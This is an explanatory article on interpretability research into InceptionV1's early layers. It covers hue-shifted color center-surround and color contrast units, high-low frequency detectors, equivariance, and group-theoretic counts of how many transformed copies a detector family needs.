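# Hue-shifted color detectors and high-low frequency detectors in the early layers of vision networks

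## InceptionV1's first layers and the idea of transformed copies

The early layers of neural networks that classify photographs learn detectors for simple visual patterns, such as edges, patches of color, and changes from sharp texture to blur. Many of these detectors come in sets whose members differ in only one respect. Some color detectors repeat the same spatial layout in red, green, blue and other hues around the color wheel. High-low frequency detectors repeat one kind of boundary, with fine texture on one side and a smooth region on the other, in different directions. Much of what researchers know about both comes from InceptionV1, a Google image classifier whose first five layers contain 1,056 detectors of all kinds.

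### The network and its training images

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 as GoogLeNet, the team's name in that year's ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a database of labeled photographs that began in 2009 with over 3 million images in more than 5,000 categories, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). The challenge uses a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. InceptionV1's detectors for parting fur fit this subset, which has 118 dog breeds but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player, scuba diver), according to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

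The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven copies of the network over 144 crops of each image. For 6.67% of the test images, the correct label was not among its top five predictions. With a single network and a single crop, this error rate was 10.07% on the validation images.

InceptionV1 has 22 layers with learned weights, most of them convolutional. A unit, which much of the literature calls a neuron, is one channel of a convolutional layer: a single function that the layer evaluates at every position of the image. At position p the unit's activation is

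activation(p) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, d) · a(i, p + d)).

The sum runs over every unit i in the layer below and every offset d inside a small window. The term a(i, p + d) is the activation of unit i at the shifted position, and b is a constant. A positive weight w excites the higher unit and a negative one inhibits it. Each weight belongs to an offset, so the weights from one lower unit form a small image, which might be positive on the left and negative on the right. This image shows where in the window the lower unit's pattern excites or inhibits the higher unit.

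| Layer | Units | Window | Grid of positions | Width of image behind one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 7 pixels |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 11 pixels |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 19 pixels |
| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 28×28 | up to 59 pixels |
| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 28×28 | up to 91 pixels |

The input picture is 224 pixels wide, so even in mixed3b an activation depends on less than half its width.

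The two "mixed" layers run several convolutions side by side and join the outputs. In mixed3a, 64 units come from 1×1 windows, 128 from 3×3, 32 from 5×5, and 32 from a branch that first takes local maxima. To save computation, a 1×1 convolution reduces the input from 192 channels to 96 before the 3×3 windows and to 16 before the 5×5. The 160 units with 3×3 or 5×5 windows therefore have no direct weights from conv2d2 units, which makes their weights harder to interpret. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) multiply the two convolutions' weights together and interpret the product, ignoring the max(0, …) step in between. They concede that removing such steps approximates the network's behavior poorly, but think it gives a reasonable idea of which lower units raise or lower a higher unit's activation.

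### How researchers find out what a unit responds to

Sometimes a unit's weights are enough to show what it detects. Mixed3a has a unit for black-and-white regions, and *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item, describes its circuit as mostly negative weights from units that respond to color. Any color in the window lowers the unit's activation, so the activation stays high only when the region is colorless. Few units are this easy to understand from their weights, and researchers usually start by looking at which inputs activate a unit.

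Feature visualization starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise one unit's activation as far as possible. Schubert and colleagues value it as causal evidence, since every departure from noise is in the picture because it made the unit respond more. They also use a variant that produces a batch of pictures and rewards differences among them, which would tend to expose a second, unrelated pattern if the unit had one. However, these pictures are extreme, and a unit could behave quite differently at the moderate activations that ordinary photographs produce.

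Dataset examples guard against that. The researcher runs real images through the network and collects the crops with the highest activations or, better, a sample from every level of activation. But photographs contain many things at once. Many of the top images for one of the curve detectors in mixed3b, the best-studied rotated family, show clocks. It took further analysis in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) to establish that the unit responds to the curved rim.

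Tuning curves, a method from neuroscience, give finer control. The researcher draws synthetic images that vary one property, such as orientation, in small steps, and plots the unit's activation against that property. The most important evidence for families comes from plotting several units on the same axes, which shows whether they cover different parts of the range, with one unit's response rising where its neighbor's falls.

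Hue is a color's position on the color wheel, measured as an angle. On the wheel that most image software uses, red is at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, cyan at 180°, blue at 240° and magenta at 300°, and opposite colors are 180° apart. Other color models space the hues differently, so the same angle can refer to a different color. Shifting an image's hue by 60° turns reds into yellows and greens into cyans, but leaves grays unchanged because they have no hue.

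Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern varies across space. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels have a frequency of 1/8 of a cycle per pixel, and stripes that repeat every 32 pixels have a frequency of 1/32. Fur and printed text contain many high frequencies, while an out-of-focus background has almost none because blur removes them. Changing an image's scale also changes its frequencies. For example, enlarging an image to twice its size halves every frequency in it.

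### The April 2020 taxonomy

In April 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a layer-by-layer classification of all 1,056 units into families. They sorted the units by hand, using feature visualizations, dataset examples, and the weights connecting each unit to the previous and next layers. They devoted whole follow-up articles to some units but spent only a few minutes on many others.

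Dynamically Typed puts 85% of the units in conv2d0, the lowest layer, into two groups, line detectors and color contrast units. The line detectors are Gabor filters, small patches of light and dark stripes that fade out toward the edges. Color contrast units respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) takes a count of 28 Gabor filters from the taxonomy, which leaves 26 or 27 color contrast units. The taxonomy lists eight groups in conv2d1, including color contrast, plain color, multicolor and low frequency. Color center-surround units, which respond to one hue in the middle and a different hue or none around it, first appear in conv2d2 and continue through mixed3b. High-low frequency detectors appear in mixed3a, where Schubert and colleagues count fifteen, about 6% of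 the layer.

The people who made these groups questioned how far to trust them. They suspected that some families were real but regarded many others as convenient categories or guesses. They also left open whether the whole scheme reflects true clusters or just helps human readers.

Dey and colleagues offer a partial check. They recorded activations from a million ImageNet images and applied independent component analysis, a statistical method that looks for separate directions of variation without labels. With 16 components, it recovered everything they had expected in both conv2d0 and conv2d1: the frequency, angle and phase of Gabor filters (phase determines which stripes are dark), and four color contrasts (green-purple, orange-blue, green-red and blue-red). Principal component analysis, a more common method, missed the green-red contrast in both layers.

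This evidence is less independent than it sounds, because the expectations came from the taxonomy and the researchers judged by eye whether a component matched, which they acknowledge risks confirmation bias. The result also concerns how units vary and provides little evidence about where one family ends and another begins. Still, an unsupervised method did find hue contrast and orientation among the main ways that activations differ, as one would hope if the families are more than a convenient way to sort units.

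### Equivariance and invariance

The word for what ties a family together is equivariance. A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Transforming the input x and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and transforming the output. Convolution provides the standard case. If one shifts an image to the right, each unit's map of activations shifts to the right as well, apart from small discrepancies that come from pooling and from skipping positions. The architecture guarantees this, because each unit computes the same function everywhere.

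The architecture doesn't guarantee equivariance to rotation or hue. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argue that InceptionV1 learns an approximate version anyway, by forming several transformed copies of one detector. In that case, g acts on the output by reordering the units.

Four units are enough to see it. Suppose they respond to fine texture at the right, top, left and bottom of their field, each with a smooth region opposite. At the center of some image x, let their activations, in that order, be

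f(x) = (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.1).

Now give the image a quarter turn counterclockwise about that point. What lay at the right is now at the top, so the "top" unit takes the value 0.9 that the "right" unit had before. What lay at the top has moved to the left, and so on around:

f(g·x) = (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0).

These are the old numbers, each moved one place along, with the last moved to the front. So g rotates the image by 90° and permutes the activations, and applying it four times restores both. If the four units were not true copies (say the "top" unit needed much finer texture than the others), the numbers would change as well as move, and the equation would not hold.

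Invariance is the stricter property f(g·x) = f(x), where the output does not change. The four activations above add up to 1.2 both before and after the turn, so a unit in the next layer that weighted all four equally would be invariant to quarter turns about that point. A single unit can be invariant to one transformation but not to another. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena et al., 2018) describes a unit that responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. Its response does not depend on the position or angle of the grid lines or on the background's color, but it does depend on the spacing and color of the lines.

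None of the four boundary units is invariant to rotation. For example, the "right" unit's activation falls from 0.9 to 0.1 under a quarter turn. That one value isn't enough to determine how the image moved. This kind of equivariance is a property of the whole family, so a missing or badly matched member matters.

### How many copies a family should have

A symmetrical pattern needs fewer copies than an irregular one, and group theory gives the exact number. A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, contains an inverse for each of its members, and stays closed when one performs two of them in a row. For a pattern and a finite group,

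number of distinct copies = (size of the group) ÷ (number of its transformations that leave the pattern unchanged).

If a transformation h leaves the pattern unchanged, then applying h followed by another transformation g produces the same copy as applying g alone. Going through the whole group therefore produces each copy equally often, once for each such h.

Take the 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° together with the 16 reflections that go with them, 32 transformations in all.

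| Pattern | What leaves it unchanged | Distinct versions |
|---|---|---|
| Center-surround | all 32 | 1 |
| Crossed hatching | 4 rotations, 4 reflections | 4 |
| Line | no turn, half turn, 2 reflections | 8 |
| High-low boundary | no turn, 1 reflection | 16 |
| S-curve | no turn, half turn | 16 |
| Spiral | no turn | 32 |

The line has only 8 versions because a half turn maps it onto itself. A half turn of a high-low boundary moves the fine texture to the other side, which makes a new pattern. The only reflection that leaves the boundary unchanged is across a line at right angles to it. This assumes that a mirrored texture counts as the same texture, which seems reasonable for a unit that responds to how fine a texture is rather than to its exact shape.

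Reflection therefore adds no new member to the high-low family. If a boundary has its fine side on the right, reflecting it across a vertical line puts the fine side on the left, as a half turn would. In general, if the fine side lies in direction θ and the mirror line in direction α, the reflected boundary has its fine side in direction 2α − θ, which a rotation can also produce. The S-curve also has 16 versions, but they consist of 8 orientations of an S and 8 of its mirror image, and no rotation can turn an S into its mirror image.

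*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) provides a test of this reasoning with the same group of 32 transformations. Gorton trained a model that uses a large set of learned features to predict the mixed3b activations for all 32 transformed versions of an image from the activations for the image itself. A feature for curves matched itself again only after a full 360° rotation, whereas a feature for lines did so after 180°. The rule requires this difference, though Gorton shows it only for a few example features.

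The 16 in the table depends on the chosen step and is not a prediction about InceptionV1, where training does not fix a step. Olah and colleagues describe ten curve detectors, which would be 36° apart if evenly spaced. Fifteen evenly spaced high-low frequency detectors would be 24° apart. The angle at which a pattern repeats does carry over to the real network. It is 360° for a high-low boundary, 180° for a line, and 90° for hatching. The same arithmetic works for hue. In steps of 30°, a colored center on a gray surround has 12 versions and a black-and-white pattern has one. For color contrast units, rotating the hue by 180° swaps the two sides, as does rotating the image by 180°, so the two rotations interact.

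### Where real families fall short

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they apply the definition loosely. Some families are missing copies that would complete the pattern. The curve detectors of mixed3b, for example, leave two wide gaps and some narrower ones in the circle of orientations. Gorton points out that a search for features spread across several units has since found many more curve detectors, so a gap among single units does not necessarily mean a gap in what the layer represents. Members of a family can also differ slightly in their wiring, and anyone who studies one unit and assumes the rest are identical will miss these differences.

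Other variations do not form a group. Later layers of InceptionV1 contain dog-head detectors for short and for long snouts, and matching detectors for humans and for dogs. Lengthening a snout cannot be applied to an arbitrary photograph, and repeating it never restores the original. Scale is an intermediate case. Changes of scale form a group, but it is infinite because repeated enlargement never returns to the original size, and a network has room for only a few sizes. InceptionV1 has circle detectors at many scales, usually small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Enlarging an image therefore moves the response from one layer to another instead of permuting the units of a single layer, and no unit takes over once a circle is too big for the largest detector.

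## Color center-surround units, which vary in hue

Color center-surround units respond to one hue in the center and an opposing hue around it, such as green surrounded by purple. They form the simplest hue family because its members differ only in hue. Olah and colleagues find these units as far up as the seventh or eighth layer of InceptionV1, which is mixed4b or mixed4c if each "mixed" block counts as one layer.

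### Rotating the image and shifting its hue

A perfectly round center-surround unit would add up how green the pixels are inside a disc and how purple they are in the ring around it, with equal weights for all pixels at the same distance from the center. Turning the image about that center moves every pixel to another spot at the same distance, so the activation stays the same. Rotation therefore produces no new members of the family. InceptionV1 approximates such a unit by combining green-purple color contrast units oriented in different directions around the center. The result can't be perfectly round because a convolution's window is a square grid. A quarter turn maps a 3×3 window onto itself, but a 45° turn moves its corners to points where the window has no weights.

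Hue shifts do produce new members. Write (c, s) for a unit that responds to hue c in the center and hue s in the surround. Shifting both hues by an angle δ gives (c + δ, s + δ), and exchanging center and surround gives (s, c). If the two hues are opposite, then s = c + 180°, and

exchange: (c, c + 180°) → (c + 180°, c)

shift by 180°: (c, c + 180°) → (c + 180°, c + 360°) = (c + 180°, c).

When the center and surround hues are opposite on the color wheel, exchanging them has the same result as rotating both by 180°. A purple-on-green unit is therefore the green-on-purple unit rotated halfway around the wheel, and the family needs no separate set of exchanged copies. This doesn't hold for other pairs of hues. With the center at 0° and the surround at 120°, exchanging them gives (120°, 0°), whereas rotating both by 120° gives (120°, 240°). In practice the match between purple and green units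 is approximate, because green's opposite is magenta and many of the colors that people call purple fall short of magenta on the wheel.

### The circuit between two layers

When one set of center-surround units feeds another in the next layer, both the inputs and the outputs change with hue. Olah and colleagues found that the weight between two units depends mainly on how far apart their center hues are. The weight is positive when the hues are the same, negative when they are close but different, and near zero when they are far apart.

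With six hues, 60° apart, one can write the weight from lower unit j to upper unit i as W(h_i − h_j), where h_i and h_j are the center hues. The numbers in this matrix are invented to illustrate the pattern and do not come from InceptionV1:

| Upper unit | Red | Yellow | Green | Cyan | Blue | Magenta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Yellow | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
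| Green | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyan | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Magenta | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. In the network, each entry would be a small grid of weights, one for each offset in the window, but a single number per entry is enough here to follow the hues.

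Suppose the image has an orange spot, somewhat nearer to red than to yellow, and the lower units' activations, in the order of the columns, are

a = (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1).

The upper red unit receives 0.8 − 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.45, and the upper yellow unit receives 0.6 − 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.15. The other four sums are negative, so with a constant b of zero the upper activations are

(0.45, 0.15, 0, 0, 0, 0).

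The red unit responds more strongly than the yellow one, by 4 to 3 in the lower layer and by 3 to 1 in the higher layer. Inhibition between neighboring hues has sharpened the response.

Now shift the image's hue by 60°. If the lower units are true copies of one another, each activation moves one place along, to (0.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0, 0). The same arithmetic gives

(0, 0.45, 0.15, 0, 0, 0),

which is the previous output, also moved one place along. It works for any input, because adding 60° to both h_i and h_j leaves their difference unchanged. All six upper units must also have the same constant b.

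Olah and colleagues write the general condition as W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), where T replaces a unit with its transformed copy. Ordinary convolution satisfies this condition for position. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) enforce it for hue by filling the hidden layers with cyclically reordered copies of one set of weights. In InceptionV1, any such regularity comes from training.

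In early layers, the negative weights come from very different hues, and in later layers they come from similar ones. Olah and colleagues explain that earlier layers have already separated very different colors by then. The matrix makes this plausible. If its −0.5 entries linked only opposite hues, as in an early layer, a red spot that gave 0.8 in the lower red unit and 0.4 in the cyan one would give 0.6 for red and nothing for cyan in the upper layer. But the same weights would leave the orange spot's red and yellow activations at 0.8 and 0.6, no better separated than before. Once a red spot no longer activates the cyan unit, inhibition between opposite hues has little effect, and the remaining confusion is between neighboring hues. Olah and colleagues give no numbers showing how gradual this change is.

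### Color against gray

Up to conv2d2, the color units mostly contrast a hue with a nearly opposite one, such as blue with yellow. From mixed3a on, many contrast a color with the absence of color.

Mixed3a's black-and-white detector, with its mostly negative weights from color units, computes roughly NOT(color 1 OR color 2 OR …). A unit with only negative weights needs something positive to start from. In a simple version this is the constant b:

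activation = max(0, b − Σ v(j) · a(j)),

where a(j) is the activation of the lower unit for hue j and v(j) is the strength of its inhibition. Take b = 0.5 and every v(j) = 1. A gray patch activates none of the color units, and the detector's activation is 0.5. A red patch that gives 0.6 in the red unit brings the sum to −0.1 and the activation to zero. A cyan patch does the same through the cyan unit, so shifting the hue changes nothing. The detector is invariant to hue although every one of its inputs depends on it.

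The invariance doesn't require perfectly matched weights. If v were 1 for red and 1.3 for cyan, both patches would still give zero, because max(0, …) turns any negative sum into zero. The mismatch would show up only with fainter colors. At an activation of 0.4 in the lower unit, the detector would give 0.1 for red and zero for cyan. A test that used only vivid colors could therefore make such a detector look more invariant than it is.

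InceptionV1 also has units that respond to black and white in one part of their receptive field and color in another. It first combines a general color signal with a black-and-white signal to form units with color on one side and black and white on the other. Later it combines those into units that respond to black and white in the center with color around it, or the reverse. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, count nine black-and-white versus color detectors in mixed3a. All nine are in the layer's 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the detectors were scattered at random, the chance of this would be below 1 in 100 million.

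That is some evidence that the group is more than a convenient label, since the network's wiring also sets it apart. The branch has the widest windows in the layer, which might explain why these detectors are concentrated there. Voss and colleagues doubt that width alone explains it, because the 5×5 branch of the next layer, mixed3b, specializes in curves and has no color units. People could also see the units' weights when they sorted them by hand, so the sorting wasn't blind to the branches.

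A hue shift turns a red center on a gray surround into yellow on gray, then green on gray, and so on around the color wheel. It can't swap the center and surround to produce gray on red, because gray has no hue to shift. Color-on-gray and gray-on-color units therefore form two separate rings, and a network could have one without the other.

Six hue shifts, each with or without swapping center and surround, make 12 transformations. As with rotated patterns, the size of each set is this total divided by the number of transformations that leave a pattern unchanged.

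| Center and surround | What leaves the pattern unchanged | Distinct versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposite hues | no change; exchange plus a 180° shift | 6 |
| Two hues 120° apart | no change | 12 |
| One hue and gray | no change | 12 |
| Any color and black-and-white | all six hue shifts | 2 |

The last row corresponds to the two kinds of unit that Olah and colleagues describe, one with black and white in the center and the other with black and white in the surround. Swapping center and surround turns one kind into the other, but both are invariant to hue, at least to the extent that the general color signal treats all hues alike.

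### How good the evidence is

Olah and colleagues say they chose the units in their hue circuit because the weights were simple. Other units have more complicated weights, including some that respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red. The circuit therefore shows that some of InceptionV1's center-surround units follow this regular pattern, but not how many.

One irregular unit is enough to break the equivariance in the calculation above. If the upper red unit instead has a weight of 1 from both red and yellow and −0.5 from their outer neighbors, green and magenta, it receives 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.3 for the orange spot. After the 60° shift, equivariance requires the yellow unit to have this value, but the yellow unit still has its old weights and gives 0.45. A family in which every unit covered 60° could be perfectly equivariant, but when only one unit is broad, no other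 unit can produce the same activation after the shift.

Olah and colleagues describe a way to test rotational equivariance directly, by rotating images that activate one unit and checking that the other units respond as expected. *Curve Detectors* reports the results of this test and of another with drawn curves, some of which activate a unit 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The December 2020 article gives feature visualizations and selected weights for hue, but no numerical measure of equivariance.

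The hues in a unit's feature visualization may not be the hues that activate it. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk studied two other image classifiers, VGG-19 and AlexNet, and found that the colors in visualizations matched the colors that activated the units "only spuriously". They used older visualization methods, so the problem may be smaller for the pictures of InceptionV1. Still, someone would have to check that a unit whose picture has a green center responds most to green.

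### What a measurement would require

Engilberge and colleagues made 100 images, each filled with a single color, and recorded each unit's activation as the hue went around the wheel. Such images would be a poor test for a center-surround unit, because the center and surround of its field have opposite preferences. Some units that had responded differently to color and grayscale photographs did not respond to any of the plain images. The researchers suspect this was because the images lacked shape and texture. Neuroscientists have seen a similar effect in double-opponent cells, which respond strongly to patterns of color but weakly or not at all to a uniform field. The test images for InceptionV1 should therefore show colored discs surrounded by rings of the opposite hue, and also discs on gray, in sizes that suit each unit's field.

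In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) measured each unit's response to all 360 whole-degree hues at fixed saturation and lightness. They counted a response as inhibition if it was below the unit's response to a black image. To find the most inhibitory hue, they used the sum before the max(0, …) step, because that step can set the responses to a wide range of hues to zero. A test of the hue circuit also needs the values from before this step, because the circuit depends on inhibition.

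Shifting an image's hue can also change its brightness. Yellow and blue at the same nominal lightness differ greatly in brightness, so a unit that is sensitive to brightness would seem to be tuned to hue. Lengyel and colleagues shift hue by rotating the red, green and blue values about the axis of grays, but this puts some vivid colors outside the range an image can hold. Moving them back into range makes the shift inexact, so even a layer designed for exact equivariance is only approximately equivariant to it. Using moderately saturated colors would avoid most of this error.

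With good stimuli, one could plot the tuning curves of all the center-surround units in a layer on the same axes. Let r_i(h) be the response of unit i when the center has hue h. If the units are copies that differ only in hue, a single curve r should fit them all after a shift:

r_i(h) ≈ r(h − h_i).

The share of response variation that the common curve explains would measure how alike the copies are. Gaps between the fitted hues h_i would reveal missing members. A unit with two peaks, such as one that Engilberge and colleagues found for red and green, would fit the curve badly if the other units had only one peak. The sample would have to include every center-surround unit in the layer, whether or not its weights look simple. Tests with hue-shifted photographs would show whether the result holds for images other than drawn discs.

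The weights allow a similar test. Six lower and six upper units have 36 weights between them, but if only the hue difference matters, six numbers determine all 36. One could fit those six numbers for each layer and report how much of the variation in the real weights they explain. This would also test the claimed move from distant to similar hues.

A third approach would not require people to choose the units. Gorton transforms one learned feature to match another as closely as possible and scores their similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Gorton suggests extending the method to hue rotation.

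## Color contrast units, which vary in both hue and orientation

A color contrast unit responds to two opposite hues side by side, such as green on the left and purple on the right, so unlike a center-surround unit, it has an orientation. Its response changes when the image rotates as well as when the hue shifts. Olah and colleagues point out that shifting the hue by 180° has the same effect as rotating the image by 180°.

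### From the first layer to mixed3b

Color contrast units share most of conv2d0 with the striped Gabor filters. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, write a Gabor filter's weights as

weight(x, y) = A · exp(−(x² + y²)/2) · cos(2πfx + φ),

where x runs across the stripes, A sets the strength, f is the frequency of the stripes and φ is their phase. Rotating and stretching this formula gives the other filters. At φ = 0 a positive stripe runs through the middle, and a half turn, which replaces x with −x and y with −y, leaves the filter unchanged. At φ = 90° the cosine becomes −sin(2πfx), which is positive on one side of the middle and negative on the other, so a half turn reverses the sign of every weight. A color contrast unit resembles this second kind of filter, with two opposite hues in place of light and dark.

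The two groups also connect to different parts of the next layer. *Branch Specialization* analyzes the absolute values of the weights between the first two layers of a retrained InceptionV1 and finds that the largest factor in which units connect is whether they respond to color or to black and white. AlexNet's first two layers are split into two halves with no connections between them. Each time the network is trained, black-and-white Gabor filters form in one half and color detectors in the other.

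Color contrast units continue through conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, and the later ones can compare the colors of much larger regions.

In the original InceptionV1, the first-layer filters of both kinds are untidy. The version in TF-Slim, a software library for building and training networks, has much cleaner filters, many of which visibly repeat one another except for rotation, scale or hue. Olah and colleagues think the likely cause is batch normalization, which the original lacks. Batch normalization rescales each unit's values across a batch of training images to keep their average and spread steady. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with that weight. The gradient has to pass back through every later layer to reach conv2d0, and if it arrives weak or noisy, the first filters may never become clean.

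This explanation is plausible, but Olah and colleagues report no experiment that isolates batch normalization from the other differences between the two versions. An untidy first layer may also do little harm to a network's performance. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) trained several networks with their first-layer filters fixed at random values. The deep networks performed almost as well as they did with a trained first layer, apparently because later layers compensated.

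Chowers and Weiss also found that trained first layers are very consistent in how strongly they respond to different spatial frequencies, even when the training labels are random. But their measure adds up squared responses over the whole layer, so it can't distinguish separate color and striped filters from mixtures of the two. Replacing a color filter p and a striped filter q with (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 leaves the total unchanged.

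### Why half a turn equals half the color wheel

Write (h, θ) for a unit that responds to hue h on the side facing direction θ and to hue h + 180° on the other side. Shifting the hue by 180° gives (h + 180°, θ), which has hue h + 180° toward θ and hue h on the far side. Turning the original by 180° gives (h, θ + 180°), which puts hue h on the far side and leaves h + 180° toward θ. These are the same arrangement, so

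(h + 180°, θ) = (h, θ + 180°).

Each letter in the table below stands for one detector. Its row gives a hue, and its column gives the side where that hue appears, with the opposite hue on the other side.

| Hue | Right | Top | Left | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 0° | A | B | C | D |
| Yellow, 60° | E | F | G | H |
| Green, 120° | I | J | K | L |
| Cyan, 180° | C | D | A | B |
| Blue, 240° | G | H | E | F |
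| Magenta, 300° | K | L | I | J |

A detector with cyan on the right has red on the left, so both descriptions get the letter C. The last three rows contain no new detectors, because they repeat the first three with each letter moved two columns along, or half a turn. Olah and colleagues' chart of these units likewise covers the full 360° of orientation but only 180° of hue. Moving past the bottom of the chart leads back to the top, with the orientation shifted by 180°.

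With eight orientations instead of four, six hues give 6 × 8 = 48 pairs of hue and orientation. Each detector matches two of these pairs, so there are 24 distinct detectors. The rule for counting copies also gives 24, because two of the 48 combined transformations leave the pattern unchanged. One does nothing, and the other shifts both hue and orientation by 180°.

The number of different pairs depends on the step sizes chosen for hue and orientation. Five hues 72° apart include no opposite hues, so combining them with eight orientations would give 40 different pairs. The closeness of 24 to the actual number of color contrast units in conv2d0, 26 or 27, therefore probably means little.

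### A color difference times a spatial pattern

The same identity follows from the weights if they have a simple form. Suppose that the weight at position p for color channel c (red, green or blue) is a product,

w(p, c) = v(c) · s(p).

Here v is a color difference and s is a spatial pattern centered on the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, with s(−p) = −s(p). For green against magenta, v could be (−1, 2, −1), which weights green positively and red and blue negatively. Shifting the unit's hues by 180° changes v to −v, or (1, −2, 1), and rotating the unit by 180° changes s to −s. Either change alone reverses the sign of every weight, but both together leave the weights unchanged, because (−v)(−s) = vs.

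First-layer filters come close to this product form, at least in one other ImageNet classifier. To make that classifier run faster, Denton, Zaremba and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation*, replaced each of its 96 first-layer filters with the best single product of a color vector and a spatial pattern. The product takes only 3 + 49 = 52 numbers, compared with 147 for the full filter (7 × 7 positions and three color channels), and they found that it approximated the original well. The product form alone doesn't guarantee the identity, since s must also change sign under a half turn and v must have no gray component.

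Any color difference is the sum of a gray part, equal in all three channels, and a color part, whose channels add up to zero. The second condition is needed because rotating the hue by 180° about the axis of grays reverses only the color part, whereas rotating the image by 180° reverses the effect of both. A unit that responds to dark blue beside bright yellow partly because of the difference in brightness therefore satisfies the identity only approximately. When v is entirely gray, as in a black-and-white Gabor filter, a hue shift has no effect.

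For some spatial patterns, a half turn is not equivalent to a 180° hue shift. A unit that detects a purple stripe between two green ones stays the same after a half turn, but a 180° hue shift makes it detect a green stripe between two purple ones. Six hues and eight orientations again give 24 distinct versions, but different pairs coincide because orientation now repeats every 180° and hue repeats every 360°.

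For units that detect color against gray, a half turn and a 180° hue shift give different results. If a unit responds to red on the right and gray on the left, a half turn gives gray on the right and red on the left, while a 180° hue shift gives cyan on the right and gray on the left. All 48 pairs are different.

No first-layer unit can properly detect color on one side and gray on the other, because its activation depends on a weighted sum of pixel values. For the unit to respond only when one side is gray, every color on that side would have to lower the sum. But if red lowers the sum relative to gray, an equally strong cyan of the same brightness raises it. The network must first separate the hues into different units and apply max(0, …), as it does for mixed3a's black-and-white detector. This fits the order in which the units appear in InceptionV1, but it doesn't explain why color against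 gray becomes common only in mixed3a, since conv2d1 could already do some of this.

### From color contrast to center-surround

Olah and colleagues trace how several green-purple contrast units combine to form two center-surround units, one with green in the center and one with purple. A green disc on a purple background has green on the left of its right edge and green on the right of its left edge. A unit that detects the whole disc should therefore receive excitation from the "green left" unit on the right side of its window and from the "green right" unit on the left side, with a similar arrangement above and below.

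A simple formula with this pattern is

W(θ, δ) = −cos(θ − δ),

where θ is the direction of the contrast unit's green side and δ is the direction from the center of the window to the position of that weight. The formula is an illustration, since Olah and colleagues show the real weights only as pictures. For the "green left" unit, θ = 180°. Its weight is +1 at the right of the window (δ = 0°), −1 at the left, and 0 at the top and bottom.

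Suppose each contrast unit has an activation of 1 where the edge matches it. The green disc matches one unit at each of four positions, for a total of 4. A straight border through the center, with green on the left, activates the "green left" unit at the top and bottom, where its weight is 0, so the total is 0. A purple disc on green gives −4, which max(0, …) changes to 0.

Rotating the image adds the same angle to θ and δ, so their difference and the total don't change. By the identity, however, a 180° hue shift adds 180° to θ alone, which reverses the sign of every weight and produces the unit with a purple center. The same green-purple contrast units can therefore supply both center-surround units, which distinguish hue but not orientation.

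Olah and colleagues describe its weights as the transpose of the weights that build high-low frequency detectors. In those detectors, inputs without a direction feed outputs that have one, and the spatial pattern of the weights rotates from one output to the next, whereas here it rotates from one input to the next.

### From black and white against color to a colorless center

The circuit that builds black-and-white versus color detectors, and then center-surround units from them, discards hue before orientation. Its first stage forms a general color signal and a black-and-white signal, each a weighted combination of several units in the layer below. Rotating the weights from these two signals produces detectors for other orientations. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) report in *Visualizing Weights* that a small number of such signals can explain the weights of the whole set of black-and-white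 versus color detectors. They find the signals with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by adding together a few recurring patterns.

Because the color signal combines many hues, these units no longer distinguish red beside gray from green beside gray, but their response does depend on whether the color is on the left or the right. The first stage therefore discards hue and adds a dependence on orientation that its inputs mostly lack.

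The second stage removes that dependence. *Visualizing Weights* examines unit 208 of mixed3b, which responds to a black-and-white center and receives its strongest weights from black-and-white versus color detectors in mixed3a. As in the green-purple circuit, the orientation of these detectors determines which are useful at each position. Their black-and-white side must face the center, so the useful detectors at the right of the window have black and white on the left and color on the right.

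To see the combined effect, Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights from conv2d2 to mixed3a by those from mixed3a to unit 208. In the product, color units have negative weights in the center, so the two stages together detect an absence of color there. After both stages, hue and orientation no longer matter, and the only distinction left is whether the black-and-white region is in the center or around it.

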